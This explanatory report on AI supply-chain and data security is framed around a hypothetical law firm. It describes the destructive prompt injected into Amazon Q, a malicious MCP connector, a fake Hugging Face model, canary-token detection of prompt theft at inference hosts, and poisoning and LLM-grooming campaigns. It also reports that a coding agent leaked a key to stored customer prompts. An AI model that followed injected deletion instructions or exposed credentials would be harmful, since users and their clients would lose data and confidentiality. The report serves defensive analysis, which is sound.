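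JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the added code started Amazon Q with a malicious prompt. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt described the job as cleaning a system and told the assistant to delete the user's files, cloud storage, servers and accounts. Because these destructive instructions were in plain English, a scanner that looks for known malicious code might well miss them.

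AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. That was luck, because Amazon had already distributed the code. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July 2025, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July.

Amazon therefore had four days to catch the change before release. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have given it a good chance of doing so, because a reviewer needs no special skill to understand an instruction to delete everything. A key with narrower permissions could have kept the attacker out of the repository.

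Settings can also arrive with other people's files. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that the software behind Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files once the user agreed to trust the project. A programmer who opens many projects a day may agree out of habit.

Connectors can also be malicious. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI assistants to other software. A developer copied the official connector for the email service Postmark and published the copy as postmark-mcp on npm, a public store of software packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16, from September 2025, added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software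 flaws, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

The attacker didn't have to trick a model. If Calder & Rowe had used this connector, the assistant could have written a good email and the associate could have approved every word, and the connector would still have added the hidden recipient afterwards. Human approval protects against leaks only if nothing can change the message after it is approved. The firm's best chance of noticing would have been the email service's log of where each message went.

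Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were affected and lost between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads each represented a different organisation. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 total downloads, so the weekly figure cannot have been typical for long. Koi also benefits from a large estimate because it sells software that checks packages like this one.

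A firm could have avoided the fake by using the connector that Postmark maintains. A firm that had already installed the fake could have pinned a clean version and compared each update with the last. One added line is easy to see that way, though after 15 harmless versions a reviewer might have stopped looking. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that didn't remove it from users' computers. To find those copies, a firm needs a list of the connectors its staff have installed.

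### Model files that run code

Some organisations download a model and run it themselves. The file that holds the model's weights, which are numbers, may also contain code. Pickle, an old and common Python format, can include instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file, so loading a model that has been tampered with may run an attacker's code. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them, so opening the file doesn't run code. A firm can refuse models in unsafe formats.

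That rule would not have stopped a fake model that appeared in May 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the fake model copied the name and description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool that a firm might well have looked for to protect client data. The instructions told users to run a separate script that contained the malicious code, so the format of the weights made no difference.

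The script first printed fake training results to look genuine. On Windows computers, it then downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords, files and browser cookies, which can let a thief into an account without the password. The attackers hid this step in a function whose name suggested that it checked the file's integrity.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names following one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The page's popularity was no evidence that the model was safe. Checking the publisher would have been more useful, because the page did not belong to OpenAI. The UK code also requires developers to publish fingerprints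 of their model files so that users can check that a copy is genuine.

An organisation can also test a downloaded model on an isolated computer that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. In this case the script would have silently failed to fetch its commands, and the tester might have concluded that the model was safe. The attackers could also have changed those commands later without altering anything on Hugging Face. Keeping a downloaded model isolated whenever it runs is therefore safer, even after it has passed a test.

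## How does confidential work leak from AI services, and how can a client find out?

Calder & Rowe rents its model, so every question its lawyers ask goes to computers the firm does not control. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported that attackers had been copying prompts at three companies that run AI models for others, without any of the three noticing. Some of the copied requests carried a setting that should have stopped the company from storing them. Dragos discovered the thefts by planting fake secrets in its own prompts and watching for anyone who used them. A law firm can do the same on a small scale, though the method is much better at catching thieves who want passwords than those who only want to read the firm's prompts.

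### Where a prompt goes

A prompt takes the shortest route when the firm's application sends it straight to the company that made and runs the model. Many routes are longer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and companies called inference providers, or model hosts, compete to do so for a fee. A router gives customers one account for many hosts and forwards each request to one of them. One router, OpenRouter, offers more than 600 models on more than 80 hosts, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026).

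Suppose Calder & Rowe's technology team switches to a router to save money. The associate's question about the hospitals now goes from the firm's application to the router, which picks a host by price or speed. The host may rent its computers from a cloud company, keep a log to investigate faults and use an outside supplier to monitor security. It may also pass some requests to another host.

Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between companies, but each company has to decrypt it to do its part. Dragos points out that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports. At Calder & Rowe, the prompt includes the passages the search has added, so one request can reveal the contract, the partner's memo and the hospitals' position.

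Logs prolong the risk of a leak because the AI service keeps them after it has answered. In October 2026, a leak at the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026).

### What a promise of zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and answers once it has processed a request. The promise usually covers routine storage, so a firm should check the contract for exceptions, such as storing data to investigate misuse.

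Even a provider that keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR) has to hold the prompt while the model processes it, and an intruder on the provider's computers can copy it during that time. The promise binds only the company that receives the request. A router can send ZDR requests only to hosts that have made the same promise, but it cannot check what they store.

A firm that has only opted out of training may wrongly believe that nobody keeps its prompts, because several privacy settings sound alike. On OpenRouter, opting out of training avoids hosts that train models on prompts, but the prompts may still go to hosts that store them. A separate setting excludes hosts that may store data, and another restricts requests to hosts that OpenRouter lists as zero data retention (ZDR).

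After a breach, a host that uses zero data retention (ZDR) may be unable to tell customers which prompts a thief copied, because it kept no record of them. Calder & Rowe would then have to rely on its own log of what it had sent.

### How Dragos baited its prompts

HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, led the study and published it on 19 November as *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and fake credentials, such as passwords or keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. These were canary tokens, planted so that any use of them would show that someone had read what they should not have.

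The AWS keys were real, but they opened only empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each secret appeared in a single prompt, so Dragos could trace an attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

The team also mapped the routes that requests took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Slightly faulty requests produced error messages. Each router included the next company's error message in its own, so the final message showed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. Customers on those routes would have struggled to list everyone who handled their prompts.

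### Three hosts that had not noticed

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the host had rejected some of these requests before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived.

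KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause. If it is right, the attacker had each prompt before the host could apply any storage rule. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting, and Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The thieves tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to create accounts that would let them return, and tried to switch on AI models they could run at the owner's expense. They sent AWS tens of thousands of requests with the planted keys. Someone also used secrets from two hosts at almost the same time from a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both.

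These attackers seem to have wanted computing power and access to other systems more than legal secrets. But the hosts were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those as well as the bait. Anyone who steals prompts to find passwords also gets any legal advice in them, and could sell it.

### Resellers who read the prompts

Some people obtained prompts without breaking in, by offering to run the models themselves. Dragos studied a marketplace where anyone can offer to run a model and the cheapest seller gets the request. Some sellers set very low prices, logged the requests and read them. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server remotely as its administrator, typing each attempt by hand.

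Clients who avoided the marketplace could still have their traffic sent through it. One of the planted keys had gone through a different router that was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that it had since stopped doing this. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so whoever controlled that text could have changed the answers as well as read the questions.

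Low prices can be a warning sign. Dragos found that some of the marketplace's cheap capacity ran on stolen keys to AI services (Cornelißen, 2026). Someone who steals a company's key can resell access to the service, then search the buyers' prompts for more keys.

Rašić argues that the affair was not a security breach, because OpenRouter worked as designed and some hosts broke their promises. This fairly describes resellers who keep logs and supports Rašić's advice to choose hosts by name, but it leaves out the three hosts where Dragos found intruders.

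### How a security system opened private links

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts sent to American hosts that offered its models, so a customer's data could have reached the lab even if the customer had deliberately chosen one of those hosts.

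Moore's report did not name the lab. Dragos later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). On 24 November, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of the links. It acknowledged that the affected requests included ZDR requests.

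Security software often opens links to check for malware, but a private link can give anyone who opens it access to the file behind it. If the hospitals' insurer shares a claim file through such a link and the associate pastes the link into a prompt, software that opens it may also obtain the file. MiniMax's monitoring therefore caused its own privacy failure, even if its purpose was protection.

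MiniMax has turned off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone outside had received prompts or answers.

That explanation doesn't account for some of Dragos's evidence. Twenty-four days after one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the lab only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

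However, MiniMax admits keeping a security log of links, which would also have contained the whole address. The people in the chat may even have been investigating Dragos's complaint. The incident proves that someone kept the link, but not that they kept the rest of the prompt. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on the chat or on later attempts to download private code mentioned in the prompts.

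American companies also revisited links. One large provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has an obvious reason to open a link once, but a customer would probably not expect it to keep the address for two months.

### What a canary can prove

If someone uses a secret that appeared in only one prompt, some person or program on that prompt's route had a copy of it. A login with a planted key is much stronger evidence of theft than an automatic visit to a link, which may come from a security scanner, as at MiniMax. The French seller typed the passwords by hand, which shows that a person had read them.

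A canary cannot always show where the copy was made. If a request passes through a router, a host and a cloud company, any of them could have leaked it. The client can narrow this down by sending some canaries directly to the host and others through the router.

Silence proves much less. Suppose a thief copies a share c of all prompts and tries each secret with probability u. If each canary has an independent chance of detection, the chance that at least one of n canaries raises an alarm is

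P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − c × u)ⁿ.

With c at 1% and u at 10%, 300 canaries give a 26% chance of an alarm, and 3,000 give 95%. If the thief never tries the secrets, u is zero and so is the chance of an alarm, however many canaries the firm sends. For example, if the supplier's lawyers obtained the hospitals' settlement figure, they could use it in negotiations without trying a planted password.

The formula's assumption of independence also fails when thefts are concentrated in time. The largest theft happened in a few short periods, when the attacker took everything. Ten canaries a day for 300 days would therefore be more likely to catch such a thief than 3,000 in one afternoon.

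Three is therefore the minimum number of breaches at the services Dragos tested, because other thieves may have copied the bait but ignored it, recognised it as a trap, or not yet tried it.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's access point for one model). Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter also notified all potentially affected customers and stressed that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

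Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three hosts, and neither has confirmed that they are the same three. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's test to run it regularly, and it requires checks before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. This is better than accepting a host's written policy, but like Dragos's test, it misses thieves who only read the data.

Several other companies published their own explanations, which show how differently ZDR performs from one kind of failure to another:

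| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected | Could ZDR have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a key to stored samples of prompts | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July 2026 | Yes, if it had kept prompts out of the samples |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server and could read requests during processing | One model, through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November 2026 | No |
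| Novita | A routing error sent requests to MiniMax | Some requests for MiniMax models, dates not given | Only if MiniMax had also honoured it |
| MiniMax | Security monitoring stored and opened links | Some forwarded requests | No, because the monitoring ignored it |

Together AI had kept samples of customer prompts in a private store for software testing. An AI coding agent then put the key to that store in a public code repository, and an outsider downloaded samples. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the downloaded samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Cornelißen reports that Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

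The dates at Together and Phala roughly fit two of the breaches that Dragos described, but Dragos has not confirmed the connection.

### Stolen tokens and keys

A thief can also reach confidential work through the services connected to an AI system. When the associate links the assistant to the firm's email, the email service issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant's connector uses instead of a password. Anyone who copies the token can usually do whatever the connector could, and doesn't face the extra login check on the associate's phone. Changing the associate's password may not stop the thief, so the firm has to cancel the token.

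In August 2025, attackers breached Drift, Salesloft's AI chat tool for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records. The attackers stole tokens for those connections and used them to copy data from the companies' own systems. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2025) traces unusual activity at several organisations to these connections. The companies were exposed because they had given a supplier standing access to their records, not because they had made a mistake with their passwords.

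*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers who collect access tokens for AI services so they can run models on someone else's account, a practice called "LLM-jacking". The three companies, which supply login, hosting and task-running tools to software developers, disclosed their breaches in autumn 2026. A law firm whose token is stolen may face only a large bill, but the harm could be much worse if the token also gives access to stored files or conversations.

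One theft can spread through several companies. On 6 October 2026, the model host Fireworks AI discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what followed at three of its customers:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there, and Uber's alerts never went off.
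- Notion found that the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant.
- Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to records of coding sessions. Some of the records contained passwords that nobody had removed.

The attacker used those passwords to get further into Cursor's systems. On 29 October, the attacker replaced a popular add-on in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy. The copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempt to gain hidden access to their computers, according to Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. Cursor accepted part of the responsibility in *An update on our recent security incident*, because it had shared the data and issued the key.

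### How a firm could find out

Calder & Rowe's own alarms would probably miss a theft at a host, because nothing unusual would happen on the firm's computers. The firm can't rely on the host to notify it either, since the three hosts in Dragos's study learned of their breaches from the researchers. Even if the host sends a notice, it may go to the company that sold the firm its software. The hospitals will normally depend on the firm to tell them about a theft.

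The firm can send canaries of its own, as Dragos recommends. They should go through the same account and route as real work, but in separate test prompts. A fake settlement letter in the client index might catch a thief, but the assistant could also retrieve it and put the false figure in real advice. The firm needs someone to receive the alerts, and it should check that its own security software isn't opening the links.

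For connected services, the firm can look for unusually large downloads or access from an unfamiliar address. These checks may miss a thief who has a supplier's valid credentials, as Uber's experience shows. The firm could also plant a decoy file that no employee or supplier has reason to open, and set an alert for any attempt to open it.

A shorter route leaves the firm with fewer companies to watch. Dragos advises customers to choose hosts by name, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that a privacy setting changes where requests go. Buying directly from the company that runs the service leaves the fewest places for a leak, though that company may still have one. Running a private router doesn't remove the problem. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers breaking into LiteLLM gateways, which do that job, and stealing the credentials they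 hold.

A firm can also leave some sensitive information out of its prompts. Atlas Cloud, which resold MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and to cancel any leaked keys. That advice works for a password, which a firm can replace in minutes, but not for a settlement figure that the hospitals' opponent has read. Hong Kong's government tells its staff not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI services. A law firm with the same rule would lose much of the assistant's value, because most of the useful questions its lawyers could ask involve a client.

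Running a model on the firm's own computers keeps prompts away from hosts and routers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, plus the cost of staff to maintain it. Dragos thinks most teams should do this only for their most sensitive work. Calder & Rowe could use such a machine for settlement strategy and keep renting a model for research on published judgments, but its lawyers would need to keep track of which assistant they were using.

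## How often do these attacks happen, and which do the most harm?

Calder & Rowe cannot guard equally against every attack, so it needs to know which are common and which do the most harm. The confirmed cases mostly involve stolen credentials, exposed interfaces and tampered software. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often poisoning happens, although according to one survey it had hit a quarter of British and American firms. Some specialists conclude that poisoning gets too much attention. Others reply that a firm is less likely to notice a successful poisoning than any other attack.

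### What each kind of evidence can show

News stories about attacks on AI often mix four kinds of evidence that answer different questions.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attack | 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor | The attack works under the stated conditions | Whether anyone has tried it outside the laboratory |
| Researchers' attack on a live system | EchoLeak, or the break-in at Lilli | A product in daily use had the weakness | Whether criminals found it too |
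| Confirmed malicious incident | The altered LiteLLM packages | Attackers do this, and it causes harm | How many similar attacks nobody noticed |
| Survey of managers | A poll about data poisoning | What managers believe or will admit | Whether they are right |

Even a simple test on live systems is easy to misread. A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search, not in their training data as the title suggests, because providers don't retrain and release a model within a day. Nobody else had written about the subject, so there were also no other pages to contradict it.

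### What the large breach reports count

The best-known cost figures come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026), which sponsors and analyses the study, reports that more than 20% of these organisations had a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The law firm Alston & Bird says the share rose from 13% to 21% in a year. The share among firms in general is probably lower, because the study includes only organisations that had been breached.

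A more widely quoted figure is that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or produce malware. The victims may not have used any AI themselves. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

When AI was the target, the most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) concludes that the problem is mainly familiar security failures rather than sophisticated attacks on models. The figures only partly support this, because the two causes account for at most 54% of cases.

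IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also puts the average cost of prompt injection at $5.89 million and that of model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at $6.07 million. But the sample is only about 126 organisations (21% of 602), spread over every kind of attack on AI, so each average may rest on a few cases. IBM gives no comparable figure for poisoning.

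The figures on access controls are more useful. Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper controls on who could reach their AI systems, whereas about 60% of the whole sample reported no such controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, the share that had an AI breach was

without controls: 0.21 × 0.92 / 0.60 ≈ 32%

with controls: 0.21 × 0.08 / 0.40 ≈ 4%.

Access controls may not explain all of that gap. An organisation that has just suffered a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate, and one that restricts access to its AI is probably careful in other ways too.

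The 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers a much larger set of cases, with 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Verdict. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Suppliers and other third parties were involved in 48% of breaches.

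Verizon's data come from 2025, before the latest models made software flaws easier to find. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* reports that Verizon's new research on AI, done with Anthropic, covers 793 attackers. That research is about how attackers use AI, so it doesn't measure how often anyone attacks an assistant like Calder & Rowe's.

### The claim that a quarter of firms have suffered poisoning

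In September 2025, IO (2025), which sells compliance software, reported that 26% of the British and American organisations it surveyed had experienced data poisoning in the past year. The claim soon appeared in headlines such as Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

The polling company Censuswide questioned 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers. With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the result by less than two percentage points. But the managers may not have been able to tell whether poisoning had happened. IO's announcement describes poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, and many firms rent their models and never see that data. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question or mention any check on the answers. Some managers may have counted failed attempts, bad data or a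 chatbot giving odd answers.

The share of managers who report poisoning depends on three unknowns:

reported share = t × d + (1 − t) × f,

where t is the true share of firms that attackers have poisoned, d is the proportion of those firms that know it, and f is the proportion of other firms that wrongly say yes. If poisoning never happened and 26% of managers misunderstood the question, the result would be 26%. It would also be 26% if attackers had poisoned 60% of firms, 40% of the victims knew, and 5% of the rest were mistaken. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases.

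Other figures suggest that 26% is too high. Only 20% of IO's respondents reported an incident involving a deepfake or cloning, which should be easier to notice than poisoned data. In IBM's study, 21% of organisations that had suffered a breach reported one that targeted AI, by any method of attack. The comparison is rough, since a firm might not count poisoning as a data breach.

The security company Vectra AI reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association, 35% of European organisations could not answer the easier question of whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them.

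### An open campaign to corrupt training data

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly urges website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Red Hot Cyber reports that the campaign's supporters believe regulation cannot stop AI and only sabotage will. Futurism repeats a claim that members work for large American AI companies, but the claim comes from a source who spoke to the news site The Register.

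Research showing that a small amount of poisoned data can plant one hidden response in a model encouraged the Poison Fountain campaign. But the campaign aims to make whole models worse, and work by Halder and colleagues suggests that this would take far more data. The campaign also needs publicity to recruit website owners, and that publicity helps AI developers find and exclude the corrupted pages.

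No published measurement shows that Poison Fountain has changed a commercial model. If it did, the harm would extend beyond the AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, which could include harm to a patient or client who relied on a wrong answer.

### The Pravda network

A network of pro-Russian websites may be a bigger attempt to influence AI. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed 193 of the sites in February 2024. Andreyeva reports in *Taming the Machines* that a company in Crimea runs the network, which mostly republishes material from Russian media and pro-government blogs. Because the sites have almost no human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that they were probably meant for AI models. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming and the sites the Pravda network, after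 the Russian word for truth.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the most widely quoted test. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false claims and produced 450 answers, 56 of which linked to the network's sites. According to the report, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its sites mostly copy other sources, so a chatbot could have picked up many of the claims elsewhere.

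Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the size of the problem and its cause. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting a claim as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. In both Manchester and Bern, they put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots four times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

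All 34 citations came in response to very specific prompts rather than the three about well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only unreliable pages. They accept that 13 prompts are too few to generalise from confidently.

Later studies asked different questions and counted different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, asked chatbots about Ukraine (reported in Desmarais, 2025, *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*). Demos, another British think tank, used claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions (reported in Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026),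 a study for a NATO research centre, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's election. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Study | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the network | Claim repeated | 33% |
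| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims, mostly obscure | Claim supported | 5% |
| ISD, reported by Desmarais | Ukraine | Link to a Russian state source | Almost 20% |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | "Lurid" claims by the sanctioned organisation | Claims endorsed or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
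| Global Disinformation Index | Data voids | Contested or false claim repeated | About 70% |

The 5% and the 70% can both be right, because a chatbot can be reliable on well-covered subjects but not on obscure ones. None of these percentages is the chance that an ordinary user will see propaganda. The models tested also differ, and OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers.

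In the newest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) ran a larger audit than earlier ones and found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than previous work had suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they used too few questions and models.

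Most of this evidence is about what chatbots find when they search, and it doesn't show that the network has changed any model's weights. Andreyeva asked four chatbots about an invented story that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Ukraine's president. Perplexity, an AI search service, confirmed the story but a week later called it an unverified rumour, which suggests that its search results had changed. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Graf and colleagues suggest that less widely used languages may be easier to saturate with poisoned training text, but the answers in Latvian, one such language, cited the fewest hostile sources.

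A chatbot failure caused by a data void can still be the result of a deliberate attack, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. Lawfare describes some of the failures as accidental and others as the result of direct attempts to corrupt the chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids, because it republishes material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

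Some developers have acted before the dispute is settled. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's websites from its training data. Removing them does not protect an assistant that searches the live web. Professionals are more exposed to data voids than most users because they ask narrow questions. If Calder & Rowe's associate looks up a small foreign supplier that appears on only three web pages, the supplier may have written all three.

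### Do stolen passwords matter more than poisoning?

The argument for putting passwords and interfaces first rests on attacks that investigators have traced. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the security company's casework and data from more than 625,000 customers. It identifies the tools developers use to build AI as the place where attacks are happening now, and describes most other AI-related threats as emerging or largely theoretical.

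In a typical case, an employee of the software company Vercel connected an outside AI tool, Context.ai, to a work account and granted it every permission. Attackers broke into Context.ai and used its access tokens to enter Vercel's internal systems. Vercel disclosed the breach in April 2026. Thefts like this pay quickly because a criminal can use or sell a working credential within hours, whereas someone who poisons a model has to wait for the poisoning to take effect and then find a way to profit from it.

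People who worry more about poisoning reply that these records mainly show which attacks investigators can see. Sophos watches computers, networks, email and accounts, which all look normal when an authorised user files a false memo. Even ordinary breaches take an average of 183 days to identify, according to SecureWorld's summary of the IBM study. The three AI hosts in the Dragos study did not notice that intruders were copying prompts.

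Recorded totals could be badly misleading if some attacks are detected more often than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators eventually discover half of all credential thefts but only one in a hundred poisonings. If they had recorded 100 thefts and two poisonings, about 200 of each would have occurred. This is a good reason to search for poisoning, but it doesn't show that poisoning is common, because the same reasoning could make any threat that is hard to detect look large.

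Some attacks fit both sides of the argument because they combine stolen credentials with manipulation of an AI system. Sophos describes a campaign in which at least 19 fake software packages installed a malicious connector. Hidden instructions then made the victims' AI assistants collect passwords and cloud keys. An intruder can also use stolen credentials to edit a system prompt or an index. Vectra AI therefore advises security teams to concentrate on who can write to their data. For Calder & Rowe, tighter access controls are the best first investment whichever side is right, although they will not stop malicious text in an opponent's letter that the firm files itself.

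Random audits would do most to settle how common poisoning is. Auditors could choose firms at random, trace the origins of documents in their indexes and look for deliberate fakes. If they found none in n firms, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below

3 / (n × s),

where s is the chance that an audit finds poisoning when it is there. With 300 firms and perfect audits, the limit would be 1%. If the audits caught only half of the cases, it would be 2%. Auditors could estimate s by planting harmless false documents in a test copy of each index and counting how many a separate team found. A very low rate from audits that reliably caught these planted documents would support those who put passwords first. If the audits regularly turned up fakes that nobody had reported, the other side would have a much stronger case.

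Harm should be measured separately from frequency, because a rare attack can still be the most damaging. Most of the cost in IBM's study comes from detecting and investigating breaches and from lost business. A hospital cannot report the cost of a wrong diagnosis that it never connects with an attack. Investigators could start to fill that gap by recording, after every AI breach, whether they checked the documents, prompts and memories for changes, and which past answers any changes had affected.

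## Can poisoned data or a backdoored model be detected?

Nobody yet has a dependable way to recognise a poisoned document, which an audit of firms' indexes would need. A firm can prove that a file has changed since someone signed it, but not that its contents were true when it was signed. In tests, filters have removed most planted passages, but also many genuine ones. Scanners have found simple backdoors in models whose files are public, but a client that rents a closed model cannot run these scanners on it.

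### Hashes, signatures and records of changes

The NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance begins with provenance, recommending a hash for each piece of data, a digital signature on each version and a change log that nobody can rewrite.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If an intruder changes "courts rarely enforce such caps" to "courts usually enforce such caps" in the retired partner's memo at Calder & Rowe, the memo's hash will no longer match the one the firm recorded when it filed the memo. A program can detect the mismatch without anyone reading the file.

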